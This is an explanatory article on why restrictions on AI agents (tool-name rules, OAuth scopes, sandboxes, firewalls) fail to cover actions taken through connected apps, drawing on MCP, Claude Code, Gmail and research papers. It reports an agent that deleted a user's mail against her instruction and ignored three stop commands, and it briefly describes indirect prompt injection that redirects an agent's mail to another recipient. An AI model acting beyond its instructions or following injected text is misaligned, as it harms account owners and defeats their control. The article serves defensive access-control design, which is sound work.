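# How restrictions on AI agents can be made to cover connected apps and accounts

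## How does an AI agent act through a connected app or account?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal that a person has set. If a manager asks an agent to arrange a meeting with a supplier, the agent may search a mailbox for the supplier's last message, look for a free hour in a calendar and send an invitation. People who use agents usually want limits on such actions, such as a ban on payments or a rule that mail to strangers needs approval. Whether a limit holds depends largely on how the agent reaches the mailbox and the calendar, because a single action may pass through several companies' software, and the limit may be written into only one company's part.

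The language model in an agent produces text, so it needs tools to act. A tool is a named operation with defined inputs, and the model calls it by writing its name and the values to use. The client is the software that runs the agent, passes these calls on and returns the results to the model. Some tools are built-in, which means the agent's maker supplies them. Others belong to a connected app, an outside service whose operations the agent can call. Companies also sell connected apps as connectors, plugins or integrations. A connected app usually works through a linked account, which is a person's or an organisation's account at the service. The agent acts in the account owner's name, so mail it sends through a linked mailbox goes out from the owner's address.

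Many connected apps use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent's software find out what tools a server offers and call them. The server is a program that may run at the outside service or on the user's own computer. Olvera (2025) writes in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, launched MCP in November 2024 so that Claude's desktop program could reach local files and simple tools. MCP had no system for checking who was calling until later, but it spread anyway because it saved developers from rewriting every tool for each agent. Its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

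That version is dated 28 July 2026 and replaced the version of 25 November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The project's roadmap, last updated in November 2026, gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### An invented office assistant

In this invented example, an AI office assistant at a mid-sized company has one built-in tool and five connected apps, each with one tool that matters here.

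| Tool | Where it comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | built-in | sends an email |
| `create_event` | calendar | creates a meeting and mails invitations to the guests |
| `share_file` | shared drive | gives another person access to a file |
| `reply_to_ticket` | help desk | answers a customer's request |
| `update_record` | customer database | changes a customer's entry, which can trigger an automatic message |
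| `run_workflow` | automation service | starts a stored series of steps, possibly in other services |

The company has given the assistant one rule, which is to ask before anything goes to someone outside the company. A rule here is a statement that a kind of action is allowed, needs approval or is forbidden. This one is defined by an effect, something reaching an outsider, and doesn't refer to any of the six tools.

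Real services use similar arrangements. Google opened its MCP server for Workspace, its suite of office software, to developers as a public preview on 1 May 2026 (Google, 2026). It now runs a separate server for each product, including Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat, and a user who wants all of them has to connect and sign in to each.

### One call from start to finish

A manager wants the assistant to set up a meeting with Dana, who works for a supplier. The manager first has to link the calendar account. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how this works for servers that the client reaches over the web. The client sends a request without credentials, and the server rejects it with the standard web error code 401 and directs the client to an authorization server, the system that issues credentials. The client opens a browser page, where the manager signs in and approves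 access. The authorization server then issues an access token, a string of characters that works only for this one MCP server. The client must attach the token to every later request. The procedure follows OAuth, the general web standard for letting a program act in an account on another service without the account's password.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes this authorization layer optional, and a server on the user's computer takes its credentials from the local environment instead. Where the layer exists, it assumes that a person with a browser is present to give consent, according to the MCP roadmap. The agent may make its calls much later, when nobody is at the screen.

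Once the account is linked, the client sends the calendar's server a `tools/list` request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the reply contains each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its inputs, which for `create_event` might be a title, a time and the guests' addresses. The reply may also contain annotations, which are the publisher's descriptions of how a tool behaves. The server can limit the list to the tools that the token's permissions cover, and it can change the list later. Before any tool is called, the server can withhold one by leaving it out of the reply, and the client can withhold one by not passing it to the model.

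The model now has the manager's request and the list, and it writes a proposal to call `create_event` for Tuesday at three with Dana's address. The proposal is still only text inside the client. An instruction to the model could have prevented it. Now that it exists, the client can check all of it, including the inputs, against a rule, or show it to the manager and wait for approval. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that the client display the inputs before it contacts the server. A client that does neither can still conform to the standard, which prescribes no particular way of involving the user.

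If nothing has stopped the proposal, the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request. The request may pass through a gateway, a checkpoint that some companies run for their network traffic. Since the July revision, every call over the web has to carry the tool's name in a header, outside the body of the message, so a gateway can recognise and refuse `create_event` without reading the rest. The specification also lets a server's developer mark certain inputs for copying into headers, but only whole numbers, single pieces of text and true-or-false values. Dana's address is in a list of guests, so it stays in the body. A gateway that uses only the headers can therefore block all new calendar events or allow them all, but it cannot single out those with an outside guest.

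The MCP server must check that the token is valid and was issued for that server. If the token lacks a permission that the call needs, the server should refuse with code 403 and name the missing permission. The client can then ask the manager to grant more permissions. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says roughly that the authorization server establishes who the caller is and what the user granted, while the MCP server checks the token and enforces its permissions and any local policy. The MCP server can also respond that it needs more input first, such as a confirmation. The client then asks the manager and repeats the call with the answer.

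The calendar service then creates the meeting in the manager's name and emails Dana an invitation. The service sends the invitation from its own machines, so neither the client nor the company's gateway handles it. The client gets back a result, perhaps "event created". Whoever wrote the server determines whether that result mentions an invitation.

### How much one scope permits

An access token carries named permissions, called OAuth scopes, which the service checks when a call arrives. Google lists fourteen scopes for Gmail. One of them, `gmail.compose`, is described as "Manage drafts and send emails." That description does not limit who may receive the mail, how many messages may be sent or what they may contain. The `gmail.modify` scope is broader and also covers reading, while `gmail.send` covers only sending and its description does not mention recipients either.

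No scope on the list permits drafting without also permitting sending. A user who wants an agent to prepare drafts for a person to review must therefore also give it the power to send, and rely on some other limit to stop it from using that power. The invented company has a harder problem, because its rule depends on whether the recipient is an outsider, and none of the fourteen descriptions distinguishes outsiders from other recipients.

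The tool list is another limit on what an agent can do, and it can change. The current version of Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* lists thirty tools, including `send_message`, `reply` and `forward`. An earlier version listed nine, none of which could send mail; the closest was `create_draft`. Yet users who followed the earlier instructions granted `gmail.compose`, so they had given permission to send mail before the server offered a tool for it. A call requires both a tool that can make it and a token that covers it, but the service can add tools without changing the permissions the user granted.

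In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) draw the same distinction in general terms between what an agent can invoke, which depends on the tools available, and what it may do, which depends on authorization. They add that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. For example, an agent may have access to a document without authority to pass it on.

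### Five places to write a restriction

The company could write its rule, or some approximation of it, in five places. These places differ in what information is available and in who has to cooperate for the restriction to work.

The rule could first be placed in the model's instructions, where it can keep its original wording and applies to all six tools at once. But the model that proposes a call must also interpret the rule, and it must recognise that creating an event with an outside guest sends that guest a message. Text that the agent reads can also interfere. Google warns that an email may contain hidden instructions that hijack a session, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

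The client's permission settings apply whether or not the model follows its instructions. They can switch a tool off or require a person's approval before the client sends a call, and the client has the call's full inputs. This makes the client an enforcement point, a place where software checks a proposed action against the rules and can stop it. Some products offer finer control over these permissions than others. The settings also cover only calls that pass through that client, so a second agent program linked to the same calendar would need its own settings.

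Sandboxes and network firewalls work at a lower level. A sandbox confines a program to certain files and operations, and a firewall restricts which addresses it can contact. Of the research systems that Zhou and Zhang review, ceLLMate intercepts a browser's web requests, and AgentBound confines the processes that run MCP servers. These controls can catch actions that never appear as tool calls, such as a script that opens its own connection. Their precision depends on how well a restriction can be expressed as limits on requests and files, and the company's rule is hard to express that way. A firewall that lets the assistant reach the calendar also lets it reach the part that emails invitations.

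The next limit is the token's scope, which the service enforces regardless of what the model writes or which client sends the call. This limit is coarse because the user can only choose among the scopes the service defines.

The remaining control is the service's own permissions, which determine what the linked account may do there regardless of who or what is using it. For example, an administrator might bar an account from sharing files outside the organisation. Google states that its MCP servers inherit the user's permissions and data controls. A call's recipients and consequences are also easiest to establish at the service, so a rule about sharing with outsiders fits better there than in a scope. But a restriction on the account applies to the manager as well as the assistant, unless the service can distinguish between them.

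Google has begun to make that separation. When a user signs in to link an account, the client's registration must include a setting that marks it as an AI agent's, and administrators can set review policies for outside agents. The server asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email or changing a shared calendar event. Google says this confirmation never overrides an administrator's block, and it advises customers to keep their client's own permission rules active. These protections cover only Google's services, so the invented company would have to look for an equivalent at its help desk, its customer database and its automation service, each with its own settings and administrator.

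## Why does a rule written for one set of actions miss the same act in a connected app?

The invented company wants its office assistant to ask before anything goes to someone outside the company, and all six of the assistant's tools can send something outside. Most software can't check this rule as written, so someone has to turn it into settings, put them where they will be applied to the tool calls, and keep them up to date. An action can be missed at any of these steps, which leaves a coverage gap. A coverage gap is an action that the rule's author meant it to cover but that no software checks against the rule.

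### The rule refers to a tool by its name

Some clients let an administrator allow, block or require approval for each tool. The client compares the name of each proposed call with the names in its rules, so even when it works correctly, a rule for one tool doesn't cover another tool that does the same thing. An administrator will probably require approval for `send_email`, for example. The assistant then asks before it emails Dana at the supplier, but not before it invites her to a meeting, gives her access to a file or answers her help-desk ticket. A record update or a workflow may also reach her without approval.

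Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, matches permission rules to tools by name. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule consists of a tool's name and sometimes a condition in parentheses. Tools from MCP servers have names of the form `mcp__server__tool`, so a rule for the built-in tools doesn't cover `mcp__calendar__create_event`. Matching is literal, so a rule for "Stop Task" matches nothing, because the tool shown on screen under that label is named `TaskStop`. Claude Code warns about this at start-up if the rule was meant to block the tool or require approval.

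Anthropic has met this problem in its own products. In Cowork, a part of Claude's desktop program, the model runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) through a tool called `mcp__workspace__bash`, while Claude Code's built-in tool for the same job is called `Bash`. Claude Code therefore applies a ban on the whole `Bash` tool to the Cowork tool too, but doesn't carry over permissions to use `Bash`. The link between the two tools works because one company makes both and knows they do the same thing. Nobody has written a similar link between `send_email` and a calendar from another company.

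The administrator could write a broader approval rule. In Claude Code, a rule for `mcp__*` matches every tool of every MCP server, so it would cover the invitation to Dana but would also make the assistant ask before it looks up a free hour. A rule about outside guests would fit better, but the rule syntax can't express it. Claude Code skips any rule in a settings file that puts a condition on an MCP tool's inputs. It accepts such a condition only in a ban that the user passes when starting the program, and even then it can't match a value inside a list, where the guests' addresses are stored. The company could instead write a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before each tool call and that can block the call or force a prompt. Whoever writes the script then has to know which inputs name a recipient in each connected app.

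### The call does not pass the place where the check happens

A rule can describe the right act but have no effect if nothing checks the act against it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to," but the agent started deleting mail. In posts that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue writes that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

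Yue gives the cause as compaction, in which an agent's software shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model can process at once. The same request had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she writes that the agent lost her original instruction during it. Futurism reports that she called it a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident.

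Yue's explanation is plausible, but it is a user's short diagnosis and covers only part of what happened. The screenshot she posted shows that she sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., first asking what the agent was doing and then telling it three times to stop, while the deletions continued. The loss of an earlier instruction doesn't explain why these later ones failed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, takes the case as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced boundary. This is compatible with Yue's explanation, since compaction would explain why the model stopped following her instruction, and the apparent lack of any check outside the model would explain why nothing else protected her mail. The screenshot also shows that the deletions ran as commands through a general tool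 labelled "Exec", so a rule about a mail-deletion tool would not have applied to them.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces its permission rules whatever the model tries. But even an enforced rule covers only the calls that pass through the point where it is enforced. Claude Code's permission rules apply inside the program, before a tool runs. The operating system enforces a separate sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses that shell commands can reach. A user can also run the whole program in a container or virtual machine to separate it from the rest of the computer.

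| Control | Shell commands | Built-in file and web tools | MCP tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | each command, before it runs | each call, before it runs | each call, before it runs |
| Sandbox | commands and the processes they start | no coverage | no coverage |
| Container or virtual machine around the whole program | covered | covered | servers on the same machine |

A restriction on a folder or domain covers more when it is a permission rule than when it is only a sandbox setting. Claude Code copies the paths and domains in its permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, so a permission rule against reading a folder limits shell commands too. It doesn't copy sandbox settings into the permission rules. According to Anthropic, if a user closes a folder only in the sandbox's settings, the built-in Read tool can still open it, and the sandbox's list of permitted domains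 doesn't limit the built-in tool for fetching web pages. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a University of Vermont help page for people who handle the university's data, describes the most common mistake as believing that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

The sandbox is also off by default. If a user turns it on but it can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has set the program to exit instead. An organisation that relies on the sandbox therefore has to check that it is running.

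An MCP server on the user's machine runs with the user's full access. A permission rule can block a call to that server, but once the rule allows the call, neither the rule nor the sandbox limits what the server does with it. Anthropic notes that isolating the whole program brings file tools, MCP servers and hooks inside the boundary. A calendar hosted by another company is still outside, so the boundary can control only the connection to it.

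GitHub describes a similar division in Copilot cloud agent, its agent for software projects. By default, the agent works behind a firewall to reduce the risk of leaking code or other sensitive information. The firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, inside the environment that GitHub provides for these jobs. It doesn't cover MCP servers or processes that start during a project's configured setup steps. An organisation's owners can set one list of permitted addresses for all their projects, but shortening that list doesn't bring any MCP server under the firewall.

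When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub attaches a warning to the agent's proposed code change, listing the address and the command that tried to reach it. An MCP server's connections can't trigger this warning, so the lack of a warning isn't evidence about those connections. GitHub says the firewall protects in common scenarios, but customers shouldn't treat it as a comprehensive security solution.

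The missing property is known in computer security as complete mediation. In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder list it among eight design principles and regard it as the main support of a protection system: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle applies to the whole system, including start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. By this standard, the setup steps that Copilot's firewall doesn't cover are a gap.

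In Saltzer and Schroeder's first model, extra hardware checks every memory reference against the permitted range. One check is enough because the processor has only one path to the memory. The office assistant has a separate path for each connected app, and most of these paths continue on other companies' machines. Saltzer and Schroeder offer their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a designer who finds a violation should look more closely at that part of the system. The invented company might reasonably accept a firewall that ignores calendar traffic if someone has established that its client checks every calendar call.

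### The restriction gets lost on the way to the token

A check can apply only the limits it receives. Zhou and Zhang give the case of a user who allows an agent to send a summary, S, to Alice. The system records this permission correctly, including the content and the recipient, but then obtains a mail service credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service confirms that the credential is valid and delivers whatever the agent submits. Both components work as designed, but the mail service never receives the limits to S and to Alice. Google's Gmail scopes leave the same gap for the invented company.

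Suppose a user allows an agent to email a report to the contact at a partner organisation. The agent can use a trusted directory to identify that contact as Alice, because the user has already permitted that choice. If the agent then retrieves a document containing an instruction to copy the report to Bob, the document has no authority to add him as a recipient. But a general permission to send mail won't stop the agent from following the instruction and emailing Bob.

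Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as a formula:

**α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧**

- P is the policy that the user approved, in this case "send S to Alice".
- M(P) is everything that implements the policy, meaning the credentials and the enforcement rules. Here it is only the credential for sending mail.
- E(M(P)) is the set of effects that those controls allow, in the form they take in the actual systems, such as a request with an email address and the number of an attached file.
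- α (alpha) is a mapping that restates those effects in the policy's vocabulary. It turns the address into "Alice" and the file number into "S".
- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects, or of sequences of effects, that the policy permits, in that same vocabulary.
- ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

In words, whatever the controls let through must be something that the policy permits. A small version of the mail case can be written out in full. Suppose the agent can attach only S or one other file, T, and can write only to Alice or Bob. The general credential allows four effects:

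α(E(M(P))) = {(send, S, Alice), (send, S, Bob), (send, T, Alice), (send, T, Bob)}

⟦P⟧ = {(send, S, Alice)}

Three of the four are missing from the set on the right, so the condition fails. It fails even if the agent has only ever sent S to Alice, because the formula covers everything the controls allow. A log with no violations therefore can't show that a rule covers everything it should. If the client checks the recipient and attachment against the user's permission before passing on each call, or if a narrower token carries both limits to the mail service, only (send, S, Alice) remains on the left and the condition holds. The condition would also hold if the controls blocked all mail. Zhou and Zhang accept that controls that are too strict preserve the restriction but prevent some useful work.

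They say that software can check the condition mechanically if three requirements are met:

1. The policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects are both in a decidable fragment, a restricted formal language in which a program can always work out whether a statement holds. Their examples are Datalog, a simple language for rules about data, and conditions over a finite set of values.
2. The mapping α errs only on the side of caution. If it can't tell exactly which resource or person an input stands for, it has to include every possibility. For a mailing list, that means everyone who could be on it.
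3. Confinement of the running software prevents effects by routes that the controls don't cover.

When a rule limits the order of actions or a running total, permitted actions might add up to a forbidden one, so the sets have to contain whole histories of actions.

The invented company could meet part of the first requirement, since it has a finite list of its staff's addresses and can define an outsider as anyone not on it. But its tools are described in ordinary prose, so the policy has no formal statement of their effects to accompany it. The `reply_to_ticket` tool takes a ticket number, and only the help desk's records show whose address belongs to the ticket. The mapping must therefore treat every address as possibly an outsider's, and the assistant must ask before every reply. The company can't confine the automation service at all, because that service runs on someone else's machines.

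Zhou and Zhang distinguish between losing a limit during implementation and failing to express it in the first place. The administrator who turned "anything to someone outside" into a prompt for `send_email` failed to express the limit, and no later component could have repaired that error. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a user who has to translate his protection needs into a radically different specification language will make errors. Zhou and Zhang recommend that the system show the user the limits clearly before approval and record the approved version, so that later checks enforce the same policy.

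### The effect happens after the call, inside the app

A client that checks every call and every input may still lack the information it needs, because the assistant's connected apps differ in how much a call shows about who will receive something.

| Tool | Does the call identify the recipient? | What determines whether an outsider receives something |
|---|---|---|
| `create_event` | yes, in the list of guests | the guests' addresses, and the calendar's practice of mailing invitations |
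| `share_file` | yes | the address of the person who gets access |
| `reply_to_ticket` | no, only by ticket number | who opened the ticket |
| `update_record` | no | automatic messages that someone has set up in the database |
| `run_workflow` | no | the stored steps and the data they use |

The calendar is easier to cover than the customer database. The calendar call contains Dana's address, so whoever writes the rule only needs to know that the service emails invitations to guests. But suppose the sales team has set the database to email customers whenever an order's status changes to "delayed". When the assistant makes that change, its call contains only a customer number, a field and a new value. Before the sales team turned on the automatic email, the same call affected nobody outside the company, so inspecting the call can't show whether it will send an email.

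The weak part of Zhou and Zhang's formula here is α, which describes an action's effect. If α inaccurately describes the update as "change a record", the effect appears to be within the policy and the update passes, even though the check itself works correctly. Zhou and Zhang suggest written effect contracts that would list what a tool may access, send and change, but they concede that such effects are hard to describe when nobody outside the service can inspect how it works.

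The older literature is less helpful here. Saltzer and Schroeder concentrate on direct access, in which a program itself reads or writes the computer's memory. Their example of indirect access is a user who asks a database for the average of numbers he supposedly can't read directly. They see no conceptual reason to treat the two differently, but they add that the detailed mechanics usually differ a good deal. They call their focus on direct access perhaps the main defect of their approach.

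A program that acts for others can also use its own permissions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics about its use, so the staff gave it permission to write files in SYSX. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL, and one user gave that name. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

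The user probably had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the write succeeded. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the user's authority to write the debugging output and its own licence to write the statistics, but it could not tell the operating system which one it was using for a particular write. He calls a program in this position a confused deputy.

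An automation service could become a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority for a requester who lacks it. Suppose an assistant may start workflows but has to ask before it emails anyone outside. A colleague has built a workflow that emails a price list to every address in a spreadsheet, and has linked it to her own mail account. When the assistant starts this workflow, the mail service receives the colleague's valid token and sends the messages. The token contains no information about the assistant or its stricter rule. An agent can also be a confused deputy itself. It acts with a manager's authority while reading documents by other people, and if it follows an instruction in one of them to send Bob a copy, the mail service receives the same credential as it would for a message the manager wanted.

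Tymshare first tried letting programs choose explicitly between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorise their holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for the output file, so permission to write one file could never be used to write the other. Hardy was an architect at a company that offered a capability-based operating system, which may partly explain his preference. His diagnosis doesn't depend on this remedy, though. Current access tokens have the weakness he describes whenever they grant a general power without tying it to the purpose it was granted for.

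### The tools change after someone writes the rule

Hardy stresses that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when Tymshare added the licence. He also explains that checking file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, the directory held sensitive files besides BILL, and someone might have had to change the compiler whenever a new file arrived.

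A list of tool names goes out of date in the same way. A company that had written one rule for each of the nine tools on Google's earlier Gmail server would have had no rule for `forward`. Yan notes that agents discover tools from many services while they run, and that no central authority verifies whether an MCP tool's name and description fully cover its effects.

A tool can also change while its name stays the same. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a tool begins forwarding data to an external service. This is a new disclosure even if the tool accepts the same inputs, but a rule that matches names will still apply to it as if it were the old tool. Zhou and Zhang propose comparing a tool's code, its developer's specifications and its observed network traffic between versions, and flagging new disclosures so that someone can decide whether the existing permission covers them. They present this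 as a direction for research. Customers of an outside calendar service usually can't see the code or outgoing traffic needed for this comparison.

An update to the client can also make an existing rule cover more or less than it did. Claude Code has a tool called WebFetch for reading web pages. Until version 2.1.268, according to Anthropic, a ban on WebFetch also blocked Claude from reading artifacts, which are pages that Claude publishes on Anthropic's own site. A user who wants to block those reads now needs a rule about the domain or about artifacts. Since version 2.1.290, a rule against reading a file also applies when a user pastes an image's path into a prompt.

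Saved approvals can also become outdated. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards designs that save time by remembering the result of an authority check, and said such results must be updated whenever authority changes. Claude Code users who approve a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again" save a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project. A user can also write a rule that allows every tool from a particular MCP server. Because the rule matches the server's name, it also covers tools the publisher adds later, which nobody at the user's company has reviewed.

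Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, reduces this risk by making refusal the default and requiring a reason for each permission. They argue that in a large system some objects will always receive too little thought. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in one that lists forbidden things tends to let something through, possibly unnoticed. If the invented company required approval for every unreviewed tool, `forward` would have needed approval on the day it appeared. This default would lead to more approval prompts, and it wouldn't protect against a reviewed tool that later starts forwarding data.

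A rule can also miss actions that are already under way. An approved message may wait in a queue while the recipient's details change or the user withdraws the approval. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request that a service has already accepted. If the company bans outside messages at noon, a workflow that the assistant scheduled that morning may still run in the afternoon unless the automation service can cancel it. Revoking access also can't recall a message that a customer has already received.

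## How can all the actions open to an agent be listed?

A rule about an effect can cover a connected app only if someone has worked out which of the app's calls have that effect. The invented company starts with six tool names and a rule about anything that reaches an outsider. To apply the rule to the tools, it needs a list with a separate line for each action that has a different effect, so one tool may need several lines.

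### From linked accounts to what happens afterwards

The company can build the list in five steps.

1. List the linked accounts. For each one, record its owner, the scopes the owner granted and any further accounts behind it. An automation service may hold its own links to other people's mailboxes, and the assistant's settings won't show them.
2. List each app's tools. The client gets them with a `tools/list` request, which should carry the assistant's own token, because an administrator's token might produce a different list.
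3. Look behind the general tools. A tool that runs a query, makes a web request, operates a browser or starts a workflow can do many different things under one name. For an automation service, this step means opening every stored workflow and reading its steps.
4. Find the inputs that change the effect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the recipient, query, path, amount and payload as examples. A calendar event without guests stays inside the company, while one with Dana on the guest list sends her an email.
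5. Find out what the service does by itself afterwards. The app's administrator can look up its notifications and automatic messages, and a trial on test data can confirm them.

Suppose the company finds two stored workflows. One emails a price list from a colleague's account, and the other posts sales totals in a chat channel for staff. Its list then looks like this.

| Tool and account | Action | Inputs that change the effect | What the service does afterwards | Can it reach an outsider? |
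|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email`, manager's mailbox | send a message | all recipients, including those in copy | delivers the message | yes, if any address is outside |
| `create_event`, manager's calendar | create a meeting | guests | emails invitations, and later any changes | yes, if any guest is outside |
| `share_file`, manager's drive | give access to a file or folder | the person; file or folder | emails a notice; shows files that staff later add to a shared folder | yes, if the person is outside |
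| `reply_to_ticket`, help desk account | answer a request | ticket number | emails whoever opened the ticket | yes, unless an employee opened it |
| `update_record`, database account | set an order to "delayed" | customer number | emails the customer | yes |
| `update_record`, database account | change anything else | field and value | nothing at present | no, until someone adds an automatic message |
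| `run_workflow`, colleague's mailbox | send the price list | none; a spreadsheet holds the addresses | emails every address | yes |
| `run_workflow`, chat account | post sales totals | none | shows them to the channel's members | no, while all members are staff |
| `run_workflow`, any account | run a workflow added later | unknown | unknown | assume yes |

The fifth step distinguishes the two `update_record` lines, which look alike in a tool list. It also shows that sharing a folder can disclose files added to it later.

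A real list would be longer, because this example includes only one relevant tool per app. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers, or about 15 per server, so five connected apps might offer 75.

### What each source of information leaves out

An MCP tool list is the easiest source to get. It shows what the agent can currently call through that server, but not what else the token would allow. For example, Google's Gmail server lists thirty tools, while the Gmail API, the set of operations Gmail offers other programs, had 79 methods in a count published in December 2025. An agent that can run scripts might call some of those methods directly if it can obtain the token. A tool list also omits after-effects unless the publisher described them.

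OAuth scopes show the worst case better than a list of the agent's tools does, because they include powers that no tool uses yet. But they leave out the details of each action. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a scope as permission for an operator, such as starting a transfer, without the operands, such as the amount and the payee.

The company can use published API descriptions to work out every method that a token gives access to. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), Google publishes the accepted scopes for every method of 517 APIs, and any one of a method's scopes is enough to call it. Microsoft publishes a similar table for Graph, its interface to Microsoft 365, and gives almost every permission a privilege level. These tables don't show which methods a particular MCP tool calls, though, and they can't include the automatic email that the company's own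 sales team set up.

Recording traffic can reveal calls that no document mentions, but only those made during the recording. In a month without delayed orders, the database would send no emails about delays. When it does send one, the email leaves from the database company's machines, so it doesn't appear in the invented company's network logs. The company would learn more by creating a test customer with an email address it controls, changing that customer's order and seeing what arrives.

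These sources are most useful together. If a token allows methods that no listed tool uses, the agent has more access than it needs. Only the app's settings directly record its automatic messages, so the fifth step requires checking them.

### Grouping methods by scope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) automates the comparison between tools and scopes. It uses each service's published table of methods and accepted scopes to arrange the scopes in a hierarchy. Scope A goes below scope B if B allows every method that A allows. MCP tools often have different names from the API methods they use, and one tool may call several methods, so the system also needs a table that matches tools to methods.

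Ranking scopes by the methods they allow can produce an order that differs from what their names suggest. In Google Calendar, `events.public.readonly` ranks above `events.readonly` because it allows more methods, even though its name sounds narrower. The scope for events the user owns allows the same methods as the one for public events, so the two rank equally even though they expose different data. The ranking therefore doesn't reliably show whose information an agent can see.

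When an agent submits a plan, the system looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers it:

**minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that every call in the plan has at least one chosen scope that covers it**

Here v is a scope, and x(v) is 1 if the system chooses that scope and 0 if it doesn't. Zhu and colleagues base each scope's cost on the number of methods it opens. The search is necessary because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the best total.

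The set of scopes with the lowest total weight doesn't always permit the fewest methods. For example, a hypothetical plan has to list events and create one. Scope R opens three methods, including the one for listing, and scope W opens eight, including the one for creating. They share two methods, so together they open nine. A third scope, F, opens those nine and one more. If each scope's weight is the number of methods it opens, R and W have a total weight of 3 + 8 = 11 and F has a weight of 10, so the system selects F and permits an extra method. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* raises the related objection that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

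Zhu and colleagues tested the system on ten real applications with 933 methods in total, using requests written by a language model. They also gave the tables and plans to five language models and asked for the smallest sufficient permissions. The proprietary models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the system's answer in 70–83% of cases, and the two open models matched it in 20–34%. The system's own answer counted as correct, so the test shows that these 2025 models were unreliable at this calculation, but not whether the published tables describe the services accurately.

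Their survey of real products is more useful to someone making a list. They compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connected apps requested with those the apps' tools needed, and found six cases where the apps requested too many. ChatGPT's Gmail connection could use 50 methods but its tools needed only 32, and its calendar connection could use 12 but needed only 5. Both advertised read-only functions but had permission to change and delete things. Claude's Google Drive connection also had more permissions than it needed, through an optional scope. The vendors may have changed these settings since December 2025, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

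The system made tasks take 1–6% longer. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. It checks only permission scopes, so once the manager has granted permission to send mail, the agent can send a message to Dana as easily as to a colleague. Zhu and colleagues suggest an extension could also check inputs such as the recipient, but they warn that people who have to approve such details may stop reading them.

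### Working out the permission from the inputs

In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each application supplies a permission function, which takes a call's name and inputs and returns the permissions the call needs. A permission consists of a resource and an action. For example, `Year(2026)::Month(June), read` allows an agent to read the calendar for June 2026. The application arranges its resources in a tree, so permission for a year includes all its months.

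Before each call, the system subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call needs, and allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose an agent asks for all events from 1 January to 15 February 2026. A function that rounds to whole months returns January and February as the permissions needed. If the user has granted only January, February remains, so the system blocks the call and shows the user the missing permission. The application also supplies the subtraction code, because only its developers know how its resources overlap.

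This design could express the invented company's rule. The calendar's developers could add a tree of recipients, with a branch for outsiders, and an action called "notify". For the meeting with Dana, the function would then return two permissions, one to create an event on Tuesday and one to notify an outsider. If the manager had granted only the first, the assistant would have to ask for the second. For the customer database, the function would also have to look up which automatic emails are switched on, since the call's inputs don't show that.

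The system has no way to check the function. If the function reports January for a call that also reads half of February, the agent can read the extra weeks without permission. Such errors are easy to make. Sharma and Grossman's sample calendar function chooses the action by looking for words such as "create" or "update" in the call's name and treats every other call as a read, so a call named `delete_event` would need only permission to read. The function is only an illustration, and they recommend requiring broad permissions for calls missing from the mapping.

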